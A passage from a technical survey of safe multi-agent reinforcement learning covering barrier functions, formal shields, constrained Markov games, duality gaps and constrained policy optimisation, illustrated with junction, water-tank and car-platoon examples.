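Results were better for slower vehicles. In simulation, eight small drones had no near-collisions under the layered method, whereas near-collisions occurred at 8.8 per cent of recorded moments under a conventional barrier filter and 9.1 per cent under a method that learns its barrier from experience.

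### Agents that join, leave and recover

A group that satisfied all its constraints may violate them as soon as a new agent arrives. Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, use barriers that also guide the system back to safety. Each agent's function is zero when the agent is safe and grows with the size of its violation. One agent's violation may increase temporarily, as long as the total for the network falls. For example, a car in a line of traffic can give up some of its safe distance to make room for a car that is about to hit it.

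Before admitting a new agent, the group plans several steps ahead. It admits the agent only if the plan keeps temporary violations within the limits each agent has set and ends in a region from which the theorem guarantees recovery.

Ohnemus and colleagues simulated lines of five and 40 cars. Two cars started in contact with the car ahead, and a faulty controller commanded every car to accelerate hard. The filter overrode these commands and restored safe distances in both cases. In a test with four miniature cars, one car joined the back of the line at high speed, and later the original leader left the line and rejoined it in the same way. Each time, the cars temporarily broke their distance and speed limits, then recovered. The team had switched off the admission checks to allow these extreme manoeuvres, and a central computer solved the planning problem, so the experiment did not test the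 full distributed protocol.

Recovery from a temporary violation makes sense when the barrier protects a buffer, such as a following distance. Recovery does not help after a catastrophe, so the limits on temporary violations must rule out every collision that would end the run.

### Learned policies with a safety layer

In Ahmad and colleagues' design, a learned policy chooses a skill for each car, and a quadratic program with barrier constraints carries it out. Learning also tunes the program's parameters, such as how early the car starts to slow down. The barrier constraints apply from the first training step, so the theorem covers training as well as deployment. The researchers report success and safety rates of at least 95 per cent in simulated road networks with many cars. Those rates allow for failures that a guarantee of permanent safety should rule out. The theorem, however, assumes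 that the constraints hold at the start and that the program can always satisfy them.

Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control*, compute the action with a direct formula instead of a quadratic program, which cut training from more than five days to between eight and ten hours. They add a slack variable for each constraint. For the two robots on the line, the slack would be the gap minus 1 metre. States in which the slack matches the true margin form a surface called the constraint manifold. The controller allows only movements along this surface and makes the slack change more slowly as it approaches zero, much as a barrier function does.

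They prove that the whole group stays safe if every agent starts on its surface and uses this controller. The proof treats the neighbours' movements as known and assumes that the controller can always compensate for them. A real agent with limited thrust may not be able to.

Guo and colleagues trained policies with three agents in six simulated environments. Between 98.6 and 99.9 per cent of agents stayed safe for a whole run, and the rate remained close to 100 per cent in tests with up to 21 agents or obstacles. They attribute the remaining violations to the time between control updates, the agents' limited view, and each agent considering only its nearest neighbours. Because these rates are per agent, a rate of 98.6 per cent with three agents means that at least one fails in between 1.4 and 4.2 per cent of runs, depending on how often agents fail in the same run.

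The learned policy contributed more to progress than to safety. In a task where agents had to spread out over several goals, the safety layer was first combined with a simple controller that headed straight for the goals. This kept 97.6 per cent of agents safe, but just 49 per cent also reached a goal, because many got stuck or took poor routes. Adding the learned policy raised these figures to 99.8 and 87 per cent. With bicycle-like vehicles, which cannot move sideways, 65 per cent succeeded even with the learned policy.

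## Blocking unsafe joint actions with shields

A shield checks a proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. Barrier-based filters work similarly for continuous motion. Shields from formal methods use a finite list of states and actions, so a computer can calculate the safe actions in each state before training starts.

### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning with a single agent. One of its examples is a controller for a 100-litre water tank. While the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in every second, and up to 1 litre a second may flow out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear.

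The designer supplies a finite model of the environment (here, how the water level can change) and a written safety rule. A program combines the two into a game in which the environment may do anything the model allows and the controller has to keep to the rule. The program starts with $W_0$, the states in which nothing has yet broken the rule, and repeatedly removes those in which no action is safe:

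$$W_{k+1} = \{s \in W_k : \text{some action keeps every possible next state in } W_k\}.$$

When no more states drop out, the remaining set $W$ is control-invariant. The shield is a table that lists, for each state in $W$, the actions that keep every possible next state in $W$.

For the tank, the game has 602 states and the program builds the shield in under a second. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, so a tank at 94 litres could fill up.

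A shield can be placed before the agent, where it limits the agent's choices to permitted actions, or after the agent, where it replaces any action that is not permitted. Either way, the table is complete before training begins, so the shield works from the first training step, when the agent still acts almost at random. In a simulated driving task, an agent without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded agent never crashed.

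A shield guarantees that no run breaks the safety rule, provided the environment does nothing that the model excludes. This holds for any learning algorithm, however little the agent has learned. The guarantee covers only safety, so a shield may let a group of agents wait forever.

### The junction as a calculation

Suppose each of the two cars at the junction can go or wait. The safe joint actions are

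$$\{(\text{go},\text{wait}),\ (\text{wait},\text{go}),\ (\text{wait},\text{wait})\}.$$

Suppose two cars meet at a junction and each can go or wait. Three of the four joint actions are safe, because the cars collide only if both go. A central shield that checks both cars' choices together can permit all three. If the cars cannot communicate, each needs its own list of permitted actions, and any action on one list must be safe with any action on the other. At least one list must therefore leave out "go", so the lists permit at most two of the three safe joint actions. If ten cars share a junction that only one may enter at a time, 11 joint actions are safe, but separate lists still permit at most two.

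A more cautious rule allows each agent only actions that are safe whatever the other does, and it performs even worse. Neither car may then go, so they avoid a collision but never cross. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows this with an abstract version of the example.

Independent random choices do not help. If the cars go with probabilities $p$ and $q$, they collide with probability $pq$, which is zero only if one of them never goes. If both probabilities are one half, the cars collide a quarter of the time, both wait a quarter of the time, and exactly one crosses half the time.

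A convention or a shared signal removes the loss. For example, the eastbound car may go only in even-numbered ten-second slots and the northbound car only in odd-numbered ones. Each car can go half the time, and they never go together. For both cars to have a chance to cross safely, they must agree on who may go when, which in this example also means agreeing on the time. If one car's clock is a second slow, both cars are allowed to go at the same time for one second in every 20. A pause between slots prevents this if it is longer than the largest possible clock error.

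### One shield for the group, or one for each area

*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) extended shields to several agents. Its centralised shield checks the joint action and, if it is unsafe, replaces it with a safe one that changes as few agents' actions as possible. The shield guarantees that the group never breaks the safety rule, but it has to know every agent's state and proposed action before any agent acts.

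In tests on four grid maps with two robots, the better of two unshielded learning methods averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions after training, depending on the map. With the shield, there were no collisions, and on three of the maps the robots also earned more reward. But the computation needed to build such a shield grows exponentially with the number of agents. Even on these small maps, the researchers could not build one for more than two robots.

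Factored shielding divides the map into blocks, each with its own shield. A robot can cross from one block to another only if both blocks' shields allow it. Otherwise, the robot takes a default action, which is to stay where it is. The computation needed to build each shield depends on the size of its block and the number of robots it can handle at once, so adding blocks requires relatively little extra computation.

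With four robots, factored shields prevented all collisions during 20,000 training episodes. Without shields, there were about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in another, though the unshielded robots earned more reward in the second task. Border crossings can also cause delays. On one two-robot map, the average reward was 38 with factored shields and 74 with the centralised shield.

The guarantee requires a default action that is always safe, which a grid robot has but an aircraft in flight does not. The researchers also drew the blocks by hand. The method saves little if many agents gather in one block.

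### Shields without communication

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a finished centralised shield into one shield per agent, and these shields exchange no messages. For each state, the algorithm picks one safe joint action and then considers the agents' other actions one at a time. It adds an action to an agent's list of allowed actions only if every joint action the lists then allow is safe. At the junction, it might start with (wait, wait), add "go" for car 1, and then reject "go" for car 2. This gives car 1 the right of way, a convention that the designers fix before either car sets off.

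Each agent must also be able to tell from its own observations which row of the table applies next, even if it cannot see what the others did. The algorithm therefore rejects actions that would leave this unclear. Melcer and colleagues prove that the separate shields enforce every rule that the centralised shield does. Their proof requires all agents to derive the same description of the situation, such as their relative positions, from what they observe. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses cases in which the agents observe different things.

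The time needed to split a shield grows only linearly with its size, but the centralised shield must be built first. For two robots on a grid, the centralised shield had 71,130 states before the researchers removed duplicates and unreachable states. Building it took about five minutes, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds.

The centralised shield permitted an average of 23.30 of the two robots' 25 joint actions per state, and the decentralised shields permitted 22.07. The difference is small because the decentralised shields are stricter only when the robots are close together. The loss can be much greater where two agents compete for the same space. At the junction, the decentralised shields block a third of the safe joint actions.

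Neither kind of shield allowed a violation in testing. In a harder task, the robots had momentum but observed only their relative positions. Starting from random positions, unshielded robots committed about 116 violations per 100 episodes. The shields prevented all violations because they tracked successive positions, from which the robots' speeds can be inferred. Melcer (2024) also reports thousands of collisions during training without a shield and none with one.

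Shielding depends heavily on how much the agents can see. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) gives each agent a shield that tracks which situations are consistent with the agent's observations so far. Yang and Yoshida tested two robots on a grid of 16 cells, nine of them blocked, with each robot choosing at random from its permitted actions.

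| Shield | Range of sight | Runs with a collision | Runs in which the shield had no safe action to offer | Runs in which both robots reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| Cautious | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 5.1% |
| Permissive | 2 cells | 0% | 0% | 92.9% |
| Permissive | 1 cell | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| Permissive | 0 cells | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

The cautious shield often kept the robots from moving. The permissive one worked well except when the robots could see nothing around them, where it failed to find a safe action in about a third of runs. Yang and Yoshida count these failures separately from collisions, but on a real road, a moving car still has to do something when its shield finds no safe action, and it may crash.

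Robots that see nothing can move safely by following a prearranged plan. In one example, Yang and Yoshida specify a sequence of safe positions that takes two such robots to their targets. Model checking, which examines every possible run of a model, showed that neither a collision nor a shield failure could occur.

### Shields that rely on promises

Sometimes an agent cannot stay safe through its own actions alone. In a line of cars, a driver can avoid hitting the car in front but cannot prevent a crash from behind. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) model such a line and assume that a crash stops both cars. A car hit from behind then loses control of its distance to the car in front, so a shield that restricts only that car's actions cannot guarantee that the distance stays safe.

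Their solution is to let each shield rely on guarantees that other shields enforce. The rear car's shield guarantees that its car will not hit the car ahead, without relying on any other shield. The next car's shield relies on that guarantee and adds its own, and so on up the line. Because each shield relies only on earlier guarantees, the reasoning is not circular. The cars do not have to communicate on the road.

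Building separate shields is much faster than building a centralised one. With two controlled cars and a reduced range of distances, the centralised shield took 78 minutes to build and the separate shields took 3 seconds. With the full range, the centralised calculation was less than 3 per cent complete after 12 hours. A single car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and copies of it worked for all nine controlled cars in a line of ten. No violations were observed.

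The cars were supposed to follow each other closely, with a penalty based on the gaps between them. The best shielded policy had a penalty of 26,435. The best unshielded policy had a lower penalty of 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

Brorholt and colleagues write the promises by hand and call finding them "an art". *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding* searches for them automatically and allows agents to rely on one another at the same time. This mutual reliance needs care, because if car 1's shield permits "go" on the assumption that car 2 will wait, and car 2's shield permits "go" on the assumption that car 1 will wait, the cars can both go and collide.

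The method avoids this by checking a whole set of promises, called a contract, at once. Together, the promises must imply the group's safety rule. It must also be possible, in the starting state, to give each agent a list of permitted actions so that any combination of one action from each list keeps every promise and leads to a state where such lists exist again. If a contract passes, agents that keep to their lists never break the rule, provided the model is accurate and each agent can work out its own list from what it observes.

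At the junction, one contract could require car 2 to always wait, and another could require it to wait until car 1 has crossed. Neither can permit all three safe joint actions at once, because each car still has its own list of allowed actions. But the group can build a library of safe contracts and test them during training to see which earns the most reward.

In one test, two robots stand on pressure plates to hold doors open while a third runs through, and the runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. The other two could step off their plates, so the runner's shield lets the runner through the doorways only if they have promised to stay on. In three of the six test tasks, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen rule without promises.

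The search takes much more computation as the group grows, because $n$ agents with $m$ candidate promises each have $m^n$ possible contracts. For a line with two controlled cars, the program examined 12,001 contracts and found 22 that were safe. Training was no slower than with ordinary shields, not counting the time needed to build the library. The tests involved only two or three controlled agents, so they provide little evidence about larger groups.

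### Wrong models, broken promises and reliance on the shield

If the tank's inlet can deliver 3 litres a second instead of 2, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 9 litres in three seconds and cause an overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues prove only that the agent cannot break the rule until the environment has contradicted the model. After that, their shield permits every action, because they compute it to enforce the rule only in environments that match the model.

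Such errors are easy to make. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of their models with "subtle but serious bugs" before they got them right. A designer can allow for more than the expected behaviour, for example by assuming an inflow of 3 litres a second and forbidding the valve to open above 90 litres. This makes the shield safer but leaves the agent fewer options. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis instead learn the shield from experience, for cases with neither a model nor a written rule. The guarantee is then weaker. Melcer's *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* describes methods that completely prevent violations when a model is available, but aims only to maximise safety when there is none.

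A broken promise can be just as dangerous. If car 1 goes because car 2 has promised to wait, and car 2's brakes fail, the two collide. The cautious rule that never lets either car go would have kept car 1 behind the line. The safety proof in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) likewise requires every agent to run the paper's safety system. One remedy is to treat an unreliable agent as part of the environment. Brorholt and colleagues do this with the front car in their line, so the shield for the car behind it allows for any acceleration the front car can have in the model. But this leaves the other agents fewer permitted actions, and there may be no shield that works.

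The agents must also use the same contract. If each of two cars follows a contract under which the other waits, both may go. The 2026 method therefore allows the group to change contracts only between training episodes, after the agents have agreed on the next one. Traffic on a public road has no such breaks, so changing contracts there would require a consensus protocol and a way to keep the cars safe until they agree.

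An agent can also learn to depend on its shield. Suppose a car always proposes "go", and the shield changes this to "wait" when necessary. If the training algorithm credits the reward to the car's original proposal, the car has no reason to learn when to wait. Two such cars would collide the first time they met without their shields. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues and Melcer and colleagues both penalise each correction, which discourages unsafe proposals. But Alshiekh and colleagues point out that unsafe actions may still be part of the final policy. In one of their grid tasks, only one agent found the best route, and it received no penalty for corrections.

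One solution is to keep the shield on permanently. This blocks unsafe joint actions only while the shield is working, so its sensors and hardware have to be as reliable as a vehicle's brakes.

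## Constrained Markov games and when penalties fail

A shield with a guarantee needs a model of the environment and a written safety rule before training starts. Where designers have no such model, they often define a cost for unsafe behaviour, set a limit on it, and let the agents learn to stay below the limit. The formal model for this is the constrained Markov game, which Altman and Shwartz studied in 2000. Write $V^{r_i}(\pi)$ for agent $i$'s expected total reward under the joint policy $\pi$, and $V^{c_j}(\pi)$ for the expected total of the $j$-th cost. The joint policy is feasible if

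$$V^{c_j}(\pi) \le \alpha_j \quad \text{for every cost } j,$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the limit on that cost.

Constraints are coupled when they depend on the agents' joint actions. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) gives collision avoidance as the example. Under coupled constraints, the policies available to one agent depend on the policies of the others. For instance, car 1 may go if car 2 always waits, but not if car 2 always goes.

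### Equilibria under a shared limit

Agents with different rewards will rarely all prefer the same joint policy, so theorists usually look for a generalised Nash equilibrium. This is a feasible joint policy $\pi^*$ such that, for every agent $i$,

$$V^{r_i}(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \le V^{r_i}(\pi^*) \quad \text{whenever } (\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \text{ is feasible.}$$

Here $\pi^*_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. If agent $i$ changes its policy while the others keep theirs, it either gains nothing or breaks a limit. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to work by Arrow and Debreu in 1954 on games without a changing state.

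Such an equilibrium meets its safety limits but can still yield a low reward. Suppose two robots stand at the ends of a beam. They get a reward of 10 if both lift and nothing if neither does. If only one lifts, the beam slides off and crushes whatever is next to it, so the designer sets a limit of zero on such accidents. Leaving the beam on the ground is then an equilibrium, because neither robot may lift alone. Lifting together is also an equilibrium, but the robots can switch between the two only if both change their actions at the same time.

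### Pricing violations for one agent

Suppose a single controller chooses between a slow setting, which earns 3 with a cost of 0, and a fast one, which earns 4 with a cost of 1. The expected cost may be at most 1/2. The best policy is to choose each setting with probability 1/2, which earns 3.5 on average.

The usual way to find such a policy is to put a price on the cost. With a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, the controller maximises the Lagrangian

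$$L(\pi,\lambda) = V^{r}(\pi) + \lambda\,\bigl(\alpha - V^{c}(\pi)\bigr).$$

The slow setting scores $3 + \lambda/2$ and the fast one $4 - \lambda/2$. A feasible policy never scores less than its reward, so the best score for any $\lambda \ge 0$ is at least the constrained optimum. The dual problem is to find the $\lambda$ that minimizes this best score. Here $\lambda = 1$ does so, and both settings then score 3.5, which equals the constrained optimum. The duality gap is the difference between the minimized best score and the constrained optimum. Strong duality holds when this gap is zero, as it is here.

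For a single agent, strong duality holds in general. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain this using the occupation measure over state-action pairs. Rewards and costs are linear in this measure, and the average of two policies' measures is always the measure of some policy. The set of possible measures is therefore convex, as the standard duality theorem requires.

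Even then, finding the correct value with the right penalty weight does not always identify the correct policy. At a weight of 1, always choosing the fast setting also scores 3.5 but reaches twice the constraint's limit, so the controller still has to find the right mixture of the two settings.

### The counterexample with two agents

Alatur and colleagues split the same choice between two agents. Each chooses action 1 or 2 once, and they share the reward $r$ and the cost $c$:

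$$r = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 2 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad c = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac12.$$

Rows are agent 1's actions and columns are agent 2's. The cost occurs only when both agents choose action 2, and the limit is again 1/2.

If the agents independently choose action 2 with probabilities $p$ and $q$, their expected reward is $3 - p - q + 3pq$ and their expected cost is $pq$. For any given cost, the reward is highest when $p = q$. The best feasible choice is $p = q = \sqrt{1/2}$, or about 0.71, which gives an expected reward of about 3.09. The agents then choose different actions about 41 per cent of the time and earn only 2 when they do.

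In the penalty problem, the agents have no reason to randomise once $\lambda$ is fixed. Their best score is the larger of $3 + \lambda/2$, when both choose action 1, and $4 - \lambda/2$, when both choose action 2. As with the single controller, this score is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it is 3.5, so the duality gap is about 0.41.

At that penalty, the only independent policies that score 3.5 are "both choose 1", which is feasible and earns 3, and "both choose 2", which always incurs the penalty. With any lower penalty, only "both choose 2" is best, and with any higher one, only "both choose 1" is best. Therefore, no penalty leads the agents to the policy that earns 3.09.

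The agents can close the gap with a shared coin. If both see the same fair coin and choose action 1 on heads and action 2 on tails, they earn 3.5 at an expected cost of 1/2, just as the single controller did. Without a shared coin, they lose 0.41 because they don't coordinate their random choices. At $\lambda = 1$, matching actions score 3.5 and mismatched ones 2.5, so this loss equals the probability that two separate coins lead to different actions.

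Chen and colleagues show that this holds for cooperative agents in general. With the penalty weight fixed, the agents face an unconstrained problem, which always has a deterministic solution that they can carry out without shared randomness. The penalty problem therefore gives the best value that the agents could reach with shared randomness. This differs from the best value they can reach without it only if every optimal joint policy requires the agents to correlate their random choices.

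Longer training does not remove the problem. Chen and colleagues analyse a standard primal-dual algorithm, which alternates between improving the policies and adjusting the multipliers. Their upper bound on its constraint violation has one term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds and another that stays at twice the duality gap. The actual violation may be smaller. However, they also construct a case in which the algorithm always produces an infeasible policy, while a method they designed without multipliers converges to the optimum. In another of their examples, the results are reversed.

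### Sharing randomness in advance

The counterexample also shows that a theorem in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs* (Khan and Subramanian, 2023) cannot be right as stated. The paper studies a team in which each agent has some private observations and some that everyone shares. (A POMDP is a Markov decision process in which the state is only partly visible.) It claims that strong duality holds even when the agents randomise independently, but the counterexample fits its model if all rewards and costs after the first step are zero.

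Khan and Subramanian (2025) change the premise in their later paper, *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies*, which states that strong duality in general requires joint randomisation because independent choices produce a non-convex set of occupation measures. Subramanian's (2026) talk, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, gives the revised result, in which there is no duality gap if the agents draw their policies jointly, but there can be one if each draws its own. The theorem therefore depends on shared randomness, which the counterexample lacks. It also needs Slater's condition, that some joint policy stays strictly within every limit, to guarantee that optimal penalty weights exist.

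Khan and Subramanian prove that a team that jointly draws one deterministic policy for each member before the run can match any expected reward and cost that it could reach by also randomising during the run. If the number of possible observations is finite, the team can also match an imaginary coordinator who sees only what all the agents see and tells each one how to respond to its private observations. The team's problem can then be treated as the coordinator's single-agent problem, to which penalty methods apply. Subramanian gives an example showing that when agents compress their histories to save memory, drawing once at the start and randomising at every step may no longer be interchangeable.

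Agents that rely on a shared random draw must agree on its result, which is itself a consensus problem. Misreading the coin only lowers the reward in the counterexample, but it could cause a crash at the junction, where the coin would decide which car goes. It is safer to make the draw before the cars set off, while they can still wait for confirmation.

If the agents face the same choice repeatedly, they can alternate between actions instead of tossing a coin. In *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025) use the multiplier as the shared signal. The agents solve the game with the current multiplier, play for a while, then raise the multiplier if the cost was over its limit and lower it otherwise. Suppose the multiplier in the counterexample starts at 0.9 and changes by 0.4 times the cost minus its limit. Both agents choose action 2,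 which raises the multiplier to 1.1. Both then choose action 1, which lowers it back to 0.9. They continue alternating, with an average reward of 3.5 and an average cost of 1/2.

Das and colleagues prove that the resulting sequence of policies satisfies the constraints with probability 1 and forms a Nash equilibrium in which the policies change over time. The result holds even if the agents have different rewards, but it requires a solver that can find an equilibrium of the unconstrained game for every penalty weight. Limiting the average makes sense in their example, where two hunters must spend a set share of their time resting, but not for a catastrophe, because alternating agents still cause the full harm in every second round.

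### How hard the general problem is

Chen and colleagues also express the agents' independence as an equation. For two agents, the occupation measure $\nu$ has to satisfy

$$\nu(s,a_1,a_2)\,\nu(s) = \nu(s,a_1)\,\nu(s,a_2)$$

in every state $s$ and for every pair of actions, where a missing action means a sum over all its values. Without this equation, the problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. With it, the problem becomes highly non-convex, and Chen and colleagues knew of no algorithm that solves it in polynomial time. The difficulty comes from the combination of safety limits and independent agents. A single agent with limits and a cooperative team without them both have efficient methods.

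Games in which agents have different rewards are hard to solve even without constraints. Das and colleagues point out that finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a one-shot game is PPAD-complete. This means it is among the hardest in a class of problems that always have a solution but are thought to have no fast general algorithm.

Some special cases are easier. Ding and colleagues study two opponents who each move through their own set of states, one trying to raise a reward and the other to lower it. The constraint limits the sum of their separate costs, as with a shared fuel budget. Their algorithm learns the unknown environment by playing, and its total violation over $T$ episodes grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. When the number of episodes rises from 10,000 to a million, the bound on the average violation falls to a tenth, but the bound on the total grows tenfold. The measure lets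 unused budget in one episode offset excess use in another. That may be acceptable for fuel, but a collision can't be expressed as a sum of separate costs, and a safe episode doesn't make up for one.

### Changing one agent at a time

Alatur and colleagues avoid a joint penalty by letting only one agent change its policy at a time. Their method, coordinate ascent, applies to constrained Markov potential games. In a potential game, when one agent alone changes its policy, a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy, called the potential, rises by exactly as much as that agent gains. If all agents share one reward, $\Phi$ is that reward. Some games with separate rewards, such as certain models of traffic congestion, also have a potential.

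The agents start with a feasible joint policy. In each round, every agent computes its best feasible policy while the others' policies stay fixed. This is a single-agent problem, so penalties work. The agents then adopt only the change with the largest gain for the agent making it. The process stops when no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the chosen tolerance. With $n$ agents, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$. Each accepted change raises it by more than $\varepsilon/2$, so the process ends within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. At that point, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by feasibly changing only its own policy.

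This guarantees an approximate equilibrium but not the best one. In the counterexample, agents that start with "both choose 1" stop immediately with a reward of 3. If agent 1 starts with action 2 and agent 2 with action 1, they earn 2. Agent 1 then switches to action 1 if it moves first, while agent 2 switches to action 2 half the time if it moves first. Both orders end at a reward of 3, but the first has no cost and the second uses up the whole cost limit.

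A feasible starting policy may be hard to compute in general, but it is easier with only one constraint. The designer can then treat the group as a single agent, find the deterministic policy with the lowest cost, and give each agent its part. All later policies must also be feasible. If an agent's solver returns a policy slightly over the limit, the group may get stuck at an infeasible policy that is not an equilibrium.

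Alatur and colleagues tested the method with two agents that cross a four-by-four grid from the same corner to the same target. Meeting in any other cell is a collision with a cost of 1, and the limit on the expected cost is 0.1. The agents started with a policy that never led to a collision and ended with one that led to a collision in 10 per cent of runs. Training made them less safe because the limit allowed some collisions and the agents could get more reward by using it up. One solution of the penalty problem led to a collision in every run.

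If the agents don't know how the environment responds to their actions, they have to learn it from samples. Alatur and colleagues prove bounds of order

$$\frac{H^8}{\varepsilon^3\zeta^2} \quad\text{with a simulator}, \qquad \frac{H^{10}}{\varepsilon^5 c^2} \quad\text{without one},$$

leaving out logarithms and the numbers of agents, states and actions. The simulator must be able to start from any state. Without one, the agents learn by acting, and the algorithm keeps their policies within the limit while they do so. Halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ multiplies the first bound by 8 and the second by 32. Both depend on the sum of the agents' numbers of actions, not on the much larger number of joint actions. But they also grow with the number of joint states, which usually increases exponentially with the number of agents.

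Both bounds make the strong assumption that any single agent can secure a positive margin below the limit, whatever the others do. This margin is $\zeta$, and $c$ is a positive margin no larger than $\zeta$. Two cars at a junction satisfy the assumption because either can prevent a collision by waiting. With three cars it fails, because if two of them always go, the third cannot stop them from colliding. Then $\zeta$ is not positive and neither bound applies.

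### Removing unsafe actions instead of pricing them

The duality gap disappears if the limit is zero, at least in a finite cooperative game that has a feasible policy. A random mixture of joint policies has zero expected cost only if every policy in it does. The best of these policies has at least as much reward as the mixture, so the agents gain nothing from a shared coin. If the limit in the counterexample is zero, any multiplier above 1 makes "both choose 1" the only best choice. However, the ever-growing multiplier remains a problem in training.

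Li and Azizan do without a price and remove unsafe actions from the agents' choices. Their full method, multi-agent dual policy iteration, keeps the joint safety policy from their search for a control-invariant set, with its safety value $V(s)$, which is non-negative where that policy keeps the group safe. Each agent also has a task policy, which pursues rewards. In each safe state, the permitted joint actions are

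$$A(s) = \{a : V(f(s,a)) \ge 0\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the next state. After any of these actions, the group can still switch to the safety policy and remain safe.

The agents then take turns improving their task policies. Given the others' current choices, each agent picks the action with the highest expected reward among those that keep the joint action in $A(s)$. An agent always has a permitted action, because the joint action was permitted before its turn and it can keep its current choice. With ten agents and five actions each, the agents compare 50 options per state in one round, instead of nearly ten million joint actions. As the safety policy improves, the safe set grows, and the agents can pursue rewards in more states. Unlike coordinate ascent, the method does not need a feasible policy at the start.

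Li and Azizan prove that the method converges to a generalised Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can raise the group's reward by changing its own policy while keeping the group inside the safe set. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, a shared reward, deterministic transitions, and policies that depend on the full state.

The result can depend on the initial policies and on the order of the turns. If the two robots start with the beam on the ground, the method leaves it there, because neither robot is permitted to lift it alone. The safe set that the method finds may not be the largest. Outside that set, the method optimizes only for safety, because it does not distinguish states that are already lost from those that a better joint policy could save.

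## Training agents to respect constraints: algorithms, guarantees and test results

The proofs for coordinate ascent and for removing unsafe actions assume a finite number of states. A walking robot has continuous joint angles and speeds, so its designers usually train neural networks on sampled runs instead. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced two algorithms for this kind of training, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which later researchers often use as baselines. Both are for agents that share one reward but have their own costs, with a limit on the expected discounted total of each cost.

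### Small steps, one agent at a time

An agent can use past runs to estimate an action's advantage, which is how much better or worse the action does than the policy's average. These estimates become unreliable if the policies change a lot, because the agents then reach states that the past runs did not cover. Both algorithms therefore limit how much a policy can change in one round. The agents update their policies one at a time, in random order, and each accounts for earlier agents' changes when it estimates the reward.

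For MACPO, Gu and colleagues derive a bound on agent $i$'s expected cost $J_i$ when the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\bar\pi$:

$$J_i(\bar\pi) \le J_i(\pi) + L_i(\bar\pi_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{n} D(\pi_h,\bar\pi_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $L_i$ is the change in cost predicted from the old data for agent $i$'s new policy, and $A_i$ is the advantage measured in cost. $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence in any state between an agent's old and new policies. It measures how much the policies differ and is zero when they are identical. Each agent looks for the policy that maximizes predicted reward minus a penalty for change, while keeping the right-hand side within its own limit and allowing the other agents to meet theirs.

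The theorem states that every joint policy in the resulting sequence satisfies all the limits and that the reward never falls. Its proof requires the first joint policy to be within the limits already.

The bound allows only tiny steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If agent $i$ is one unit of cost below its limit and $L_i$ is zero, the divergences of all agents can total at most 1/39,600. The probability of any action can then change by less than half a percentage point in a round.

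### A gap in the safety theorem

In this model, an agent's cost depends directly on the state and its own action, but not on other agents' actions. Gu and colleagues argue that this is realistic because an action has only local effects at first and affects other agents later, through the state. But the term $L_i$ omits these later effects, since it covers only agent $i$'s own change of policy.

Suppose car 1 is parked with its engine off and incurs a cost of 1 if car 2 hits it. Nothing car 1 does affects this cost, so its advantages are all zero, and so are $L_1$ and $\nu_1$. The bound then implies that car 1's expected cost cannot rise, but it does rise if car 2 drives less carefully. The theorem therefore cannot hold as stated when one agent can put another into a costly state.

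Giving car 2 the same cost would help, because car 2 would then account for its own effect. But if both cars are moving, each can still use up the same slack in one round. A full fix would replace $L_i$ with the predicted effect of all the agents' changes on agent $i$'s cost, and compute $\nu_i$ from the advantages of joint actions. The agents would then have to estimate how each agent's actions affect everyone's costs.

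### What the practical versions leave out

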